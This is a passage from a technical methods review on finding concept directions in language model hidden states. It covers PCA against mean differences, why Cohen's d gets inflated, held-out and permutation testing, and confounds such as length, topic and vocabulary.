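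The review's sentiment was still present in both cases, but it was no longer the largest source of variance. In plots of the first three components, the hidden states formed two large groups, split by the random word in one case and by Alice's opinion in the other, and each group contained smaller groupings by sentiment.

PCA was more robust than CCS to an opinion that the prompt only implied. The researchers showed the model examples in which Alice, who dislikes capitalism, misclassified every text about a company. Almost half of the CCS directions then predicted Alice's wrong answers for company texts, while PCA still mostly gave the correct topic. But the plots showed separate clusters for company texts and other texts, so a somewhat different dataset might have given another result.

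PCA's accuracy can change even when no distraction is deliberately added to the prompt. On TruthfulQA, an instruction to interpret questions literally raised its accuracy in Chinchilla, although the statements being judged stayed the same. Differences between prompts were less systematic in other models. Whether truth is the largest source of variance can therefore depend on wording that has nothing to do with which statements are true.

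### Do concepts lie in low-variance directions?

These examples don't show whether the concept is usually the largest source of variance. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) argue in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* that it usually isn't. They studied 17 models and 27 concepts defined by word pairs, such as male and female nouns, countries and capitals, and verb forms. For each concept, they computed the mean difference between the final-layer hidden states of the paired words.

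They then ranked the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix from largest variance to smallest. For each concept direction, they took eigenvectors from the top of the ranking until these contained half of the direction's squared length, then measured how much of the total variance these eigenvectors covered. The average was 93% for concept directions and 76% for random directions. The other half of a typical concept direction's squared length therefore lay among eigenvectors that together held only 7% of the variance.

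Some models differ from the average. In the two Llama 3.2 models, concept directions were no further down the list than random ones, and in OLMoE they were nearer the top, at 62% compared with 74% for random directions.

More importantly, the covariance matrix comes from the unembedding matrix, not from hidden states. The unembedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the model uses it to turn its final hidden state into scores for the next token. PCA of texts uses the covariance of hidden states, and hidden states could differ a lot along a direction in which the vocabulary vectors barely differ. Acharya and colleagues say they did not test the spectrum of the hidden states. The finding therefore makes it plausible that concepts lie outside the leading components of hidden states, but does not show it.

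The result depends on the choice of vectors. When the researchers took the differences between the paired words' vectors in the unembedding matrix itself, the concepts tended to align with the high-variance directions instead.

Acharya and colleagues also considered whether subtraction created the result. Two paired words may both have large projections onto the leading eigenvectors, and subtracting one from the other cancels whatever they share there. To rule this out, they found directions without subtraction, using either sparse autoencoders (networks that learn to rebuild hidden states from a small number of learned vectors) or the weights of linear probes. They gave each direction a score that is negative when the direction leans towards low-variance eigenvectors, and the scores were negative for both methods.

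Random directions also have negative scores, which weakens this check. Their scores are negative because a random direction spreads its squared length evenly over the eigenvectors, while the variance is concentrated in the first few. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the average score was −0.185 for the probes, −0.175 for random directions and −0.272 for the mean differences, so the probes scored much closer to random directions than to the mean differences. The evidence is stronger for Gemma 2 2B, where the researchers' plots show nearly all the autoencoder directions beyond the range of random ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the probes failed on 25 of the 27 concepts, with 50% accuracy.

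The title's other claim, that syntax occupies the high-variance directions, also has modest support. The researchers trained probes to identify parts of speech from either the top or the bottom tenth of the eigenvectors. The top tenth gave higher accuracy in six of eight models, but only by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points, and the bottom tenth did better in both Qwen 2.5 models. The researchers tested only contrasts between single words, not concepts such as honesty or fear in longer texts.

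Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, measured variance in the text representations themselves. The dataset contains 636 short sentences, each scored from −5 (despair and collapse) to 5 (calm and compassion). Zhao fitted a regularised linear regression to predict the score from each of five representations. Four came from models built to produce sentence vectors, and the fifth was the last token's hidden state at layer 24 of Qwen 2.5 3B.

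The regression explained 63–79% of the variance in the scores of held-out sentences. But the direction it used accounted for only 1.6–4.8% of the variance in the representations, with the highest share in Qwen, even though Zhao wrote the sentences to differ in state of mind.

These shares are small, but much larger than those of random directions, which averaged between 0.05% and 0.26%. The direction also carried much of the information about the score. Deleting it from the Qwen hidden states reduced the explained variance in the scores from 78% to 27%, while deleting a direction that Zhao fitted to shuffled scores left it at 78%.

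A direction with 4.8% of the variance could still be close to PC1, because PC1 may itself hold a small share in a space with thousands of dimensions. The figure may also understate the concept's share, because regression, like the Fisher direction, gives less weight to directions along which the texts vary for other reasons. The counterpart of the mean difference would normally hold more of the variance.

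## How much of a large Cohen's d comes from the way it was computed?

Cohen's d divides the gap between two groups' means along a direction by the spread along that same direction, so d can be large even if the concept is not the largest source of variance. But d can also be large for reasons other than the concept. If researchers score a direction on the texts that produced it, or keep the best of many directions, they can get a d well above Cohen's threshold for "large" from groups of texts that do not differ. Dividing by a different measure of spread can also change d severalfold.

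### Scoring the texts that produced the direction

Suppose a researcher takes 80 texts from one source, randomly labels 40 of them "fear" and 40 "neutral", and computes the mean difference. The two averages will differ by chance, and the mean difference points along that chance difference. If the researcher then projects the same 80 texts onto it, the "fear" texts will score higher on average.

The size of this effect follows from the covariance matrix of the hidden states, Σ, and the number of texts in each set, n.

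1. The average of n texts has covariance Σ/n, so the difference between two such averages has covariance 2Σ/n. Its expected squared length is 2 tr Σ / n.
2. Along the mean difference, the gap between the sets equals the length of the mean difference. The squared gap is therefore about 2 tr Σ / n.
3. Because chance differences are larger along directions of high variance, the variance along the mean difference is about tr(Σ²) / tr Σ, which is at least as large as the average variance per coordinate.
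4. Dividing the squared gap by this variance gives d² ≈ 2(tr Σ)² / (n tr(Σ²)).

This simplifies to

d ≈ √(2r/n), where r = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

The quantity r is the effective number of dimensions. It equals k if the hidden states vary equally along k directions and not at all along the others, and is smaller if a few directions dominate. For example, if one component accounts for half of the variance, r is at most 4. The table gives the d that the formula predicts when there is no real difference.

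| Effective dimensions (r) | 20 texts per set | 40 texts per set | 200 texts per set | 1,000 texts per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 768 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 4,096 | 20.2 | 14.3 | 6.4 | 2.9 |

These values are calculated rather than measured. GPT-2 small's hidden states have 768 coordinates. If they all varied equally and independently, random labels would give a d of 6.2 with 40 texts per set. Real hidden states vary much less evenly, so the bottom rows are worst cases. But even with 20 effective dimensions, random labels would give a d of 1.0.

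Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013) show the same effect with simulated data in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*. They drew two samples of 50 points from a single 1,000-dimensional normal distribution and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. The samples looked well separated along the classifier's direction. For data like these, the formula gives a d of 6.3 along the mean-difference direction.

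When two sets of texts really differ, chance differences between the samples still increase the measured d. If the hidden states vary equally along r dimensions and the true mean difference has a d of D, the direction estimated from n texts per set has a d of about √(D² + 2r/n) on those texts and about D²/√(D² + 2r/n) on new ones. With D = 2, r = 100 and n = 40, d is 3.0 on the original texts and 1.3 on new texts. With random labels, and so no real difference, the values are 2.2 and 0. The d on the original texts therefore overstates the real effect, and is not much higher than the 2.2 from random labels. With 160 texts per set, the real difference gives 2.3 on the original texts and 1.7 on new ones, both closer to the true value of 2.

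PC1 does not have this problem, because PCA does not use the labels. With random labels and 40 texts per set, the d of PC1 varies around zero with a standard deviation of only about 0.22. Comparing PC1 with the mean difference on the original texts therefore favors the mean difference. The Fisher direction overfits more than the mean difference, because it also fits chance patterns in the within-class covariance. With random labels, 100 dimensions of equal variance and 100 texts per set, the mean difference has a d of about 1.4 and the Fisher direction has a d of about 2.0.

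Deleting neutral components can also raise the d that random labels would give. In the smaller Qwen model that Khan and colleagues tested, one component accounted for nearly all the variance in neutral text, so r was almost exactly 1. Random labels on 50 texts per set would then give a d of about 0.2. Deleting that component leaves 895 dimensions, and if they all varied equally, random labels would give a d of about 6. They don't vary equally, so the true figure would be lower, but a rise in d after deletion is still convincing only when it is measured on texts that weren't used to find the direction.

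Some studies deliberately score the original texts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computes an index called d′ on the projections of the training activations. When the two sets are the same size, d′ equals the absolute value of Cohen's d. It describes how the training data are arranged but is a poor estimate of how well the direction will separate new texts. Comparing two datasets by d′ is also risky, even if they contain the same number of texts, because r may differ between them.

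### Choosing the best neuron or layer

Selection can inflate d even if each direction is fixed in advance. Suppose there are 4,096 independent neurons and 20 texts per set, with no real difference in any neuron. The d of a single neuron then has a standard deviation of about 0.32, but the largest of the 4,096, ignoring sign, is typically about 1.3. A researcher who reported only that neuron would be reporting an effect much larger than Cohen's threshold for "large".

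Neurons in a real layer are correlated, so there are fewer independent chances of a large d and the expected maximum is lower. Using more texts also lowers it. Zheng and colleagues had 1,000 texts on each side, so the largest d produced by chance among the 14,336 neurons in a layer should be only about 0.2. Their threshold of 0.8 is therefore high enough to exclude neurons that would be selected by chance.

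The average d of a selected group is biased upwards for the same reason. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranks learned features by d and reports averages of 0.675 to 1.043 for the top 100. The size of the selection bias in these averages depends on the number of texts, and one could estimate it by rescoring the same 100 features on new texts.

Choosing the best layer can also raise d. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports d for each of four models at the layer that best separates texts about self-harm. The study uses d because the raw gaps differ by orders of magnitude between models, which is a good reason to standardise. But the best of many layers will usually have a higher d than a layer chosen in advance, and a model with more layers has more chances of a high value.

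With 20 new texts per set and no real difference, the median size of d at one layer is about 0.2. If a model had 32 independent layers, the median size of the largest d would be about 0.8. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the median for a real 32-layer model lies between these two values. Using some texts to choose the layer and others to compute d removes the bias from picking the layer with the largest d.

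### The spread of all the texts

Studies also divide the difference between group means by different quantities and call every result d. In *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, Lakens (2013) criticizes researchers for giving one name to effect sizes calculated in different ways.

One alternative is the standard deviation of all the projections together, ignoring the labels. This includes the gap itself. If the sets are equally large and have a within-class spread of s, the variance of all the projections is s² plus a quarter of the squared gap. Dividing by its square root gives

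d_all = d / √(1 + d²/4)

As d grows, the gap dominates both the numerator and the denominator, and d_all approaches 2.

| Cohen's d (within-class spread) | d_all (spread of all texts) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 |
| 1.5 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 1.96 |

The two versions are almost the same for small effects but differ for large ones. A reader who mistook a d_all of 1.86 for an ordinary d would expect the two curves to overlap by 35%, but the actual overlap is about 1%. The ceiling on d_all depends on the sizes of the sets, and is 3.3 if only one text in ten carries the concept.

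The best-known use of this version is the word-embedding association test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. The test uses two sets of target words, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. Each target word's score is its average cosine similarity with the first attribute set minus its average cosine similarity with the second. The effect size is the difference between the two target sets' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words.

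Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, prove that this effect size lies between −2 and 2 when the target sets are equally large. It reaches 2 only if all the words in the first set share one score and all the words in the second share a lower one. They also point out that a change in the variance of the scores can change the effect size without changing whether the two sets are separable, which is also true of ordinary Cohen's d.

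Schröder and colleagues' algebra also shows that WEAT closely resembles the methods for finding concept directions. Once every word vector is scaled to length one, a target word's score is its dot product with the difference between the two attribute averages, so WEAT projects words onto a mean difference. But WEAT takes the direction from the attribute words and computes the effect size from the target words, so it avoids the inflation that comes from scoring the texts that produced the direction.

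### Paired texts and tokens

With matched pairs, a researcher can divide the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. Lakens calls this version d_z. If both sets have a spread of s and the projections of paired texts have a correlation of ρ, the differences have a standard deviation of s√(2(1 − ρ)), so

d_z = d / √(2(1 − ρ))

d_z equals the ordinary d when the correlation ρ between paired texts is 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, d_z is 2.2 times as large as d, so a d of 0.8 corresponds to a d_z of 1.8. If the paired texts are uncorrelated, d_z is 29% smaller than d.

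High correlations are likely when pairs share a template or topic, as researchers intend when they match texts. The figure of 2.3 standard deviations calculated earlier for Lin and colleagues' fast and slow solutions is a d_z.

Lakens describes two views of the paired effect size, d_z. Some researchers want an effect size that does not depend on the study's design, and regard d_z as an overestimate. Others consider variation between individuals irrelevant to their hypothesis and are happy to remove it. For concept directions, the choice depends on how the direction will be used. If it will be used to compare two answers to the same question, d_z is appropriate because the answers form a pair. A monitor that reads one new text at a time has no paired text whose score it could subtract, so the ordinary d is the relevant figure.

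Treating tokens as separate texts causes a different problem by making the standard error too small. Ten texts of 100 tokens give 1,000 projections, but tokens from one text share its topic, style and author. If the projections of two tokens from the same text have a correlation of 0.2, a standard formula for clustered data divides the sample size by 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8. The 1,000 tokens are then equivalent to about 48 independent observations, and a standard error based on 1,000 is too small by a factor of 4.6. Longer texts hardly help, because with this correlation ten texts can never be equivalent to more than 50 independent observations.

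Computing d from individual tokens also changes its value. Tokens vary more than averages over whole texts, so the token-level d is usually smaller, although it looks more precise. Stories that share a prompt or topic can also form clusters, as tokens from the same text do.

### Small samples

Even a correctly computed d is uncertain when there are few texts. It is also slightly too large on average, because the within-class spread in a small sample is sometimes much too small, and dividing by it produces very high values. Lakens recommends a correction by the statistician Larry Hedges:

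g = d × (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9))

Hedges' correction for small samples multiplies d by 0.96 when each set has ten texts, so 1.86 becomes 1.78. It does not correct for overfitting. With 768 dimensions and 40 texts per set, random labels give a d of 6.2, which the correction would reduce only to 6.1.

A confidence interval is more informative. For a direction fixed in advance, the standard error of d is approximately

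√((n₁ + n₂) / (n₁n₂) + d² / (2(n₁ + n₂)))

For a d of 1.86 with ten texts per set, the standard error is √(0.2 + 0.086), or about 0.54, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.9. This corresponds to an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.98. With 100 texts per set, the interval for d would be 1.5 to 2.2.

The formula assumes that the texts are independent, the projections are roughly normal, and the difference between the class means is divided by the within-class spread. It does not apply to d_all, d_z, or a d chosen because it was the largest.

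### A fear direction in GPT-2

One person's informal experiment from April 2026 shows how hard it can be to interpret a reported d. It tested whether GPT-2 small had a fear direction like those that Sofroniew and colleagues had found in Claude. The experiment used 40 pairs of prompts, with ten held out. Each pair contrasted a frightening situation with a calm one without using emotional words, such as the edge of a rooftop with the edge of a meadow, or a parking garage at midnight with a living room at sunset.

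The experimenter computed the mean difference at each of the model's 12 layers and reported d values between 1.50 and 1.86. The value peaked at layer 7 and then declined. On the held-out pairs, the fearful and calm prompts did not overlap at any layer.

Using held-out pairs was good practice because it rules out the inflation that comes from scoring the original texts. But the two results are hard to reconcile if d is the ordinary version and both describe the same ten pairs. In the final layer, the calm prompts averaged about −49 and the fearful ones about 8, a gap of 57. With that gap, a d between 1.50 and 1.86 implies a within-class standard deviation of 31 to 38. A calm prompt one standard deviation above the calm average would then score at least −18, and a fearful prompt one standard deviation below the fearful average would score at most −23, so some overlap between the two sets would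 be normal.

If the projections followed normal curves with a true d of 1.86, two samples of ten would be completely separate only about 6% of the time. With a true d of 1.50, this would happen about 2% of the time. The 12 layers all process the same prompts, so their results are not 12 independent coincidences. An uneven distribution could also explain the result. If one fearful prompt scored extremely high and the other 19 lay close together, d could be as low as 0.45 without any overlap.

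A simpler explanation is that the experimenter divided the difference in means by the spread of all the prompts together. The values would then be d_all, which cannot exceed 2, and the ordinary d would range from about 2.3 to 5.1. Two samples of ten almost never overlap when the true d is 5.1, but they overlap about 84% of the time when it is 2.3. This explanation is an inference from the numbers, and only the code for the calculation could confirm it. Alternatively, the values of d may come from different prompts than the overlap result.

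The conclusion depends on which formula produced the values. If they are ordinary d, the interval is about 0.8 to 2.9 at the best layer and 0.5 to 2.5 at the worst, so ten pairs give little reason to prefer layer 7. If they are d_all, the separation is much stronger than the experimenter believed, and comparing the values with Cohen's threshold of 0.8 understates it.

The experimenter then steered the model at layer 7, using one prompt about accidentally reading a roommate's private messages. At a strength of 5, the output stayed on topic but described a romantic betrayal that was not in the prompt. At 10, it repeated phrases about being confused, and at 15, about being angry. Subtracting the direction made the text incoherent immediately. The experimenter concluded that GPT-2 has the direction but that the experiment did not confirm any coherent effect on its behaviour, and noted that GPT-2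 tends to repeat itself when its hidden states are disturbed. The repeated phrases also do not clearly indicate fear.

### Held-out texts and cross-validation

The most direct remedy for overfitting is to find the direction on one set of texts and compute d on another. If there is no real difference, the held-out d is zero on average, however many dimensions the hidden states have. In one check, *Skin-Deep* (2026), a study of how safety training changes a model's hidden states, fits a direction on one set of harmful and benign prompts and measures the separation on different prompts, using the pooled within-class spread.

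Both members of a matched pair should go on the same side of the split, as should all texts on one topic. If one story about a burglary is used to find the direction and another from the same prompt is used to score it, part of the score may come from what the two stories share.

Holding out texts leaves fewer for finding the direction, but cross-validation reduces this loss. For example, a researcher with 100 pairs can divide them into five groups of 20, find a direction on four groups, score the fifth, and repeat until every group has been scored. The five directions differ slightly, so their projections may differ in scale and mean. Computing d within each group and then averaging the five values avoids mixing projections from different directions.

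Researchers have to make every choice that depends on the labels using only the training groups, including the choice of layer, neurons, number of components to delete and strength of regularisation. If they choose the layer by its cross-validated d and report that same d, selection inflates the result again.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test shows how large a d the whole procedure produces when the labels are randomly shuffled. Wei and colleagues' version is called DiProPerm, for direction, projection and permutation.

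1. Find a direction using the true labels.
2. Project the texts onto it and compute a statistic, such as d.
3. Shuffle the labels, find a new direction from the shuffled labels, project the texts onto it and compute the statistic again. Repeat this many times and count how often the shuffled result is at least as large as the original.

The researcher must find a new direction for each shuffle of the labels. In the example with 768 dimensions and 40 texts per set, random labels gave a d of 6.2. If the researcher kept that direction and shuffled only the labels attached to the projections, about 97% of the shuffled d values would be between -0.5 and 0.5, and 6.2 would look highly significant. With a new direction for each shuffle, the shuffled values would also be around 6.2. In Wei and colleagues' simulation, retrained directions separated the shuffled labels about as well as the first direction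 had separated the original ones.

The same rule applies to selecting a layer. A researcher who reports the best of 32 layers should find the best layer again after every shuffle, then compare the original maximum with the maxima from the shuffles. Ponde and colleagues followed the same rule in their covariance test by recomputing the covariance difference after every shuffle.

Random directions do not provide the same check, because they are not fitted to the labels and so cannot reveal overfitting on the texts that produced a direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) can use them as a control because it scores separate test texts. It tests directions that distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary conversations. At every layer of six models, random directions had an average AUROC of about 0.5 on 100 test texts of each kind, while the fitted directions reached at least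 0.7. The average would be about 0.5 even if many random directions separated the texts, because a random direction with an AUROC of 0.7 is exactly as likely as its opposite, which has 0.3. The narrow spread around 0.5 is more informative, and shows that few random directions separate the texts.

A permutation test also needs a statistic that suits the question. Cohen's d is a rescaled t-statistic when the set sizes are fixed, and Wei and colleagues show that a permutation test based on a t-statistic can give a significant result when the two distributions have the same average. They drew 50 points from a 1,000-dimensional normal distribution and 50 from a distribution with the same average but heavier tails. The t-statistic was larger than most of the values it took when the labels were shuffled, but the difference between the sample averages was not.

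The cause is the spread in the denominator. Each point helps determine the direction, so its projection includes a contribution from its own squared length. Under the true labels, the points in each set have similar lengths, so they receive similar contributions. Shuffling mixes points of different lengths in each set, which increases the within-class spread and lowers the values of d for the shuffled labels. A significant result for d may therefore mean only that fear texts vary more than neutral texts. Wei and colleagues prove that, for equally large sets of normally distributed points, using the plain gap as the statistic gives an exact test of whether the averages are equal.

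*Skin-Deep* also uses permutational multivariate analysis of variance (PERMANOVA), a permutation test that does not require a direction. It compares distances between full hidden states from the same set with distances between those from different sets. It can show that the two sets differ, but it does not give the d of any direction.

Permutation tests also need enough possible ways to assign the labels. With three texts in each set, there are only 20 ways, so no p-value can be below 0.05. With ten texts in each set, there are 184,756. If the texts are in matched pairs, the researcher should swap labels only within pairs, which gives 1,024 ways for ten pairs.

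Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, show that d can be large even when a test has almost no power. They built steering directions for risk-taking in four open models. Some directions changed how the models described themselves in questionnaires, and others changed how much risk the models took in simulated gambling tasks. The researchers then asked whether directions that affected the same kind of output were more similar to each other than to directions that affected the other kind.

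Their d therefore compares cosines between directions, not projections of texts. Following WEAT, they divided the difference between the two groups' mean cosines by the standard deviation of all the cosines, so d cannot be much above 2. The main test compared two directions that affected behaviour with five that affected questionnaire answers. The d was between 1.65 and 1.80 in the four models, but seven directions can be split into groups of two and five in only 21 ways, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048.

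A second test compared two directions built from the models' own choices with two built from instructions to take or avoid risk, and d was even larger, from 1.68 to 1.89. Four directions can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so even if the labels meant nothing, the true split would have the largest d one time in three. The smallest possible p-value was therefore 1/3, which was the result for every model.

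Kocielnik and colleagues state that these p-values "should not be read as evidence" and rely instead on the size of d and its consistency across models. The consistency is some evidence, but the four models are not independent tests, because the researchers built the directions in the same ways for each one.

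## Does the direction track the concept or another difference between the texts?

Testing on held-out texts and with shuffled labels can rule out chance as the source of a large d, but it can't identify which difference between the two sets the direction reflects. For example, if every fear text is a story and every neutral text is an encyclopedia entry, a storytelling direction will separate new texts from the same two sources as well as a fear direction would.

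### How other differences enter PC1 and d

If a hidden state is a sum of vectors, so is the mean difference:

δ = g₀c + g₁f₁ + g₂f₂ + …

Here c is the concept's direction, the f's are the directions of other properties, and each g is the gap between the two sets' averages on that property.

Suppose the texts have a standard deviation of 1 within each class in every direction, and the class means differ by 1 along the concept axis and by 3 along a perpendicular genre axis. The mean difference is (1, 3), and projecting the texts onto it gives a d of 3.2. The pooled texts have a variance of 3.5 along this direction and 1 along every perpendicular one, so PC1 is the same direction. Both methods therefore find a direction with a cosine of 0.95 with the genre axis and 0.32 with the concept axis. New texts from the same sources again give a d of 3.2, but texts matched for genre give only 0.32.

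Many properties can play the part of genre:

- Length affects averaged hidden states and, as Li and colleagues found for single words, can even become PC1.
- Fear texts contain more hospitals and dark forests, and more words like "scream", so topic and vocabulary differ.
- Stories use more names, past tense and quotation marks than factual articles do.
- If fear texts tend to end in an exclamation mark and the researcher records the last token, the mean difference includes the difference between two punctuation marks.
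- If one model wrote the fear texts and people or another model wrote the neutral ones, the sets differ in favourite phrases and in how predictable they are. Hollowell avoided this by having Claude write both the stories and the neutral dialogues.

A random split gives the training texts and the held-out texts the same confounds, so the score on held-out texts stays high.

### Reasoning features that respond to single words

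*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests whether features with a high Cohen's d track reasoning or just the words that often accompany it. The features are learned vectors that a sparse autoencoder uses to rebuild hidden states. Earlier studies had labelled some of them "reasoning features" because they were more active on reasoning text than on other text.

The researchers used two reasoning datasets, one of worked solutions to hard mathematics problems and one of reasoning about general questions. They compared 1,000 texts from each with 1,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, all cut to 64 tokens. For each feature, they took the highest activation at any token in a text, computed d between the two sets, and kept the 100 features with the highest d. Across 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the average d of these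 features was between 0.68 and 1.04, far higher than chance would produce with 1,000 texts per set.

The researchers then looked up the tokens that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them, usually three, into ordinary text from the Pile. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens, such as at the start or scattered through the text. They classified each feature by the largest d between texts with and without the insertion.

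| Effect of the inserted tokens | Range over the 14 combinations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Large (d of at least 0.8) | 23–66% of features | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 6–16% | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 14–25% | 18% |
| Negligible | 10–55% | 26% |

Between 45% and 90% of the features responded at least a little to words inserted into text without any reasoning. Inserting the words had an average effect of d = 0.52 to 1.47, about as large as the original difference between reasoning and other text. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, inserting tokens raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning. The effect on the median was weaker. It rose from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for real reasoning.

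The results also vary between models. In two older Gemma 2 models, only 43–56% of features responded, with an average d below 0.3. Scoring each text by its highest activation probably increased the effect, because a single inserted token can then determine the score. If the researchers had averaged over all tokens, that token would have had less than a sixtieth of the weight.

For features that did not respond to inserted tokens, the researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples. Gemini guessed what pattern a feature detected, then wrote texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and reworded reasoning texts to avoid the pattern. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if its activation was above 50% of the maximum activation on reasoning texts. A reworded reasoning text counted if its activation was below 5% of that maximum.

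None of the 248 features tested this way met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. One feature responded to sentences of the form "To do this, I first need to", including in tourist directions to a ruined temple. Another responded to words such as "separately" and "individually", including in advice on packing china. A third partly tracked the full stops and commas in sentences that announce a plan.

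The researchers conclude that a difference in activation provides only a hypothesis about what a feature represents, which must then be tested by trying to refute it. They do not rule out that some features represent both a verbal cue and reasoning, or that a model spreads reasoning over many features.

The search for counterexamples is a strict test because Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five new texts of each kind per round, and even a good feature may have a few exceptions. Some of the texts "without reasoning" also contain practical reasoning, such as working out whether a car's tyres need air. The result therefore shows that none of the 248 features is perfectly specific to reasoning, but some may still be related to it. The insertion test is more informative because it measures an average effect.

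### Why consistent cues have an advantage

The study also gives a mathematical reason to expect this result. It models the hidden state of a reasoning text as av + bg, where v is the direction of a cue that recurs in every text, such as the word "wait". The random vector g is spread over many other directions and represents everything that differs from one piece of reasoning to the next.

Training penalises a sparse autoencoder for using many features at once. In the model, this penalty shrinks every coordinate towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any smaller than that amount to zero. Suppose a and b are both 1 and g spreads over 100 directions. The cue's coordinate is then 1, while the others are typically about 0.1. Shrinking every coordinate by 0.2 keeps 64% of the cue's squared length but only about 1% of the rest.

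The mean difference has no such penalty, but it is also biased towards the cue. Because g averages to zero over many texts, the average hidden state contains only av. The cue's consistency then raises Cohen's d, since a property that barely varies within the reasoning texts adds little to the within-class spread.

However, the model assumes that pieces of reasoning have nothing in common except the cue. If reasoning also has a constant component of its own, the mean difference will be a mixture of that component and the cue.

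### Choosing the neutral texts

Neutral texts determine which confounds the subtraction cancels. Researchers use four main kinds.

| Neutral texts | What subtraction cancels | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs, with one or two words changed | Length, format and most of the topic | The changed words, including how common they are |
| Texts on the same topic without the concept | Topic | Tone, intensity and vocabulary, and genre unless it is also matched |
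| Texts about other concepts | Whatever the concepts share, such as a template | Whatever sets this concept apart from that group |
| Random text | What nearly all text has in common | Almost every confound |

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) used two of these approaches to study whether Claude models can detect when a researcher adds a concept vector to their hidden states. Some vectors came from pairs of prompts, such as one containing text in capital letters and a control. For 50 other concepts, Lindsey recorded the hidden state just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other words.

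The second method subtracts the average vector for other words, which cancels the template and the request to talk about something. The result still reflects every other way the word differs from an average word, including its rarity and length. "Kaleidoscopes" and "dirigibles" are both on Lindsey's list, and their vectors may partly resemble each other because both words are rare. Lindsey also points out that the negative of a word-minus-average vector has no obvious meaning, whereas the negative of a vector from a pair points from one described case to the other.

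In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) extended the experiment to 821 concepts in two large open models. They describe their vectors as the difference between prompts related to the concept and neutral prompts. If the neutral prompts do not name a concept, every vector includes the effect of naming any concept, so even unrelated concepts will have similar vectors. Subtracting the average of all 821 vectors would remove this shared part.

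When the baseline is made up of other concepts, the direction depends on which ones are included. Suppose we want a direction for fear, and unpleasant emotions sit at 1 on an axis of unpleasantness while pleasant ones sit at −1. If the baseline has equal numbers of both, its average is 0 and the fear direction keeps all of fear's unpleasantness. If the baseline contains only unpleasant emotions, its average is 1 and the unpleasantness cancels. A researcher who wants to distinguish fear from general unpleasantness should use the baseline of unpleasant emotions.

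Subtracting a shared average can also make concepts look like opposites. If a researcher subtracts the average of K concept vectors from each of them, the resulting vectors add up to zero. If these vectors have equal lengths, the average cosine between pairs is −1/(K − 1), which is −0.2 for six emotions but only −0.006 for the 171 emotions in the Anthropic study. Lindsey avoids the problem by taking the average over a separate list of words.

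### Controls for length, topic and vocabulary

The most direct control is to choose texts so that the two sets have the same lengths and topics. When the texts already exist, a researcher can instead estimate how much of d a measured confound explains. Let d_L be Cohen's d for length itself, and let r be the correlation between length and projection within the sets. If the relationship is linear and the same in both sets, length contributes r·d_L to the gap, measured in units of the within-class spread. Removing the effect of length also reduces the spread by a factor of √(1 − r²), so

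d_adjusted = (d − r·d_L) / √(1 − r²)

For example, suppose a direction has a d of 2, the sets differ in length by a d_L of 2.5, and r is 0.6. The adjusted d is (2 − 1.5) / 0.8, or about 0.6, so most of the separation is associated with the difference in length. The same formula works for any numerical property, but only if the researcher measures it.

Matching length by adding words can create a new difference. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify the emotion in a text from the last token's hidden state. To test whether a prompt with worked examples gave different results from a plain instruction only because it was longer, they lengthened the instruction to within one token of the prompt with examples. For tweets, in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was 79% accurate with the short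 instruction, 75% with the worked examples, 56% with the lengthened instruction and 54% with no instruction. The two prompts of almost equal length differed by 19 points, so the content of the added words evidently mattered more than their number.

A researcher can check for differences in vocabulary with a bag-of-words classifier, which uses how often each word occurs in a text but not the order of the words. The researcher trains it on the texts used to find the direction and computes the d of its scores on the same held-out texts. If word counts separate the sets as well as the direction does, the dataset can't show that the direction tracks anything beyond vocabulary. The direction might still do so, and texts that word counts misclassify can reveal it. For example, "She could not make her hands stop shaking" suggests fear without naming it, and "There was nothing to be afraid of" is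 calm even though it mentions fear. Hong's scenarios, which imply an emotion without naming it, are a test of this kind.

A third control keeps the wording fixed and changes only how strongly the concept applies. For example, a researcher can lower the number in "We are walking across a frozen lake, and the ice is 40 centimetres thick" in steps to 2. A fear direction should give higher scores as the ice gets thinner, although the sentence hardly changes in length, topic or punctuation. The direction might just respond to small numbers, so the researcher also needs a sentence in which danger grows with the number, such as one about the depth of a flood. Sofroniew and colleagues ran a graded test with Claude and found that their emotion vectors tracked its reaction as a user's scenario became more dangerous.

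### Transfer to another dataset

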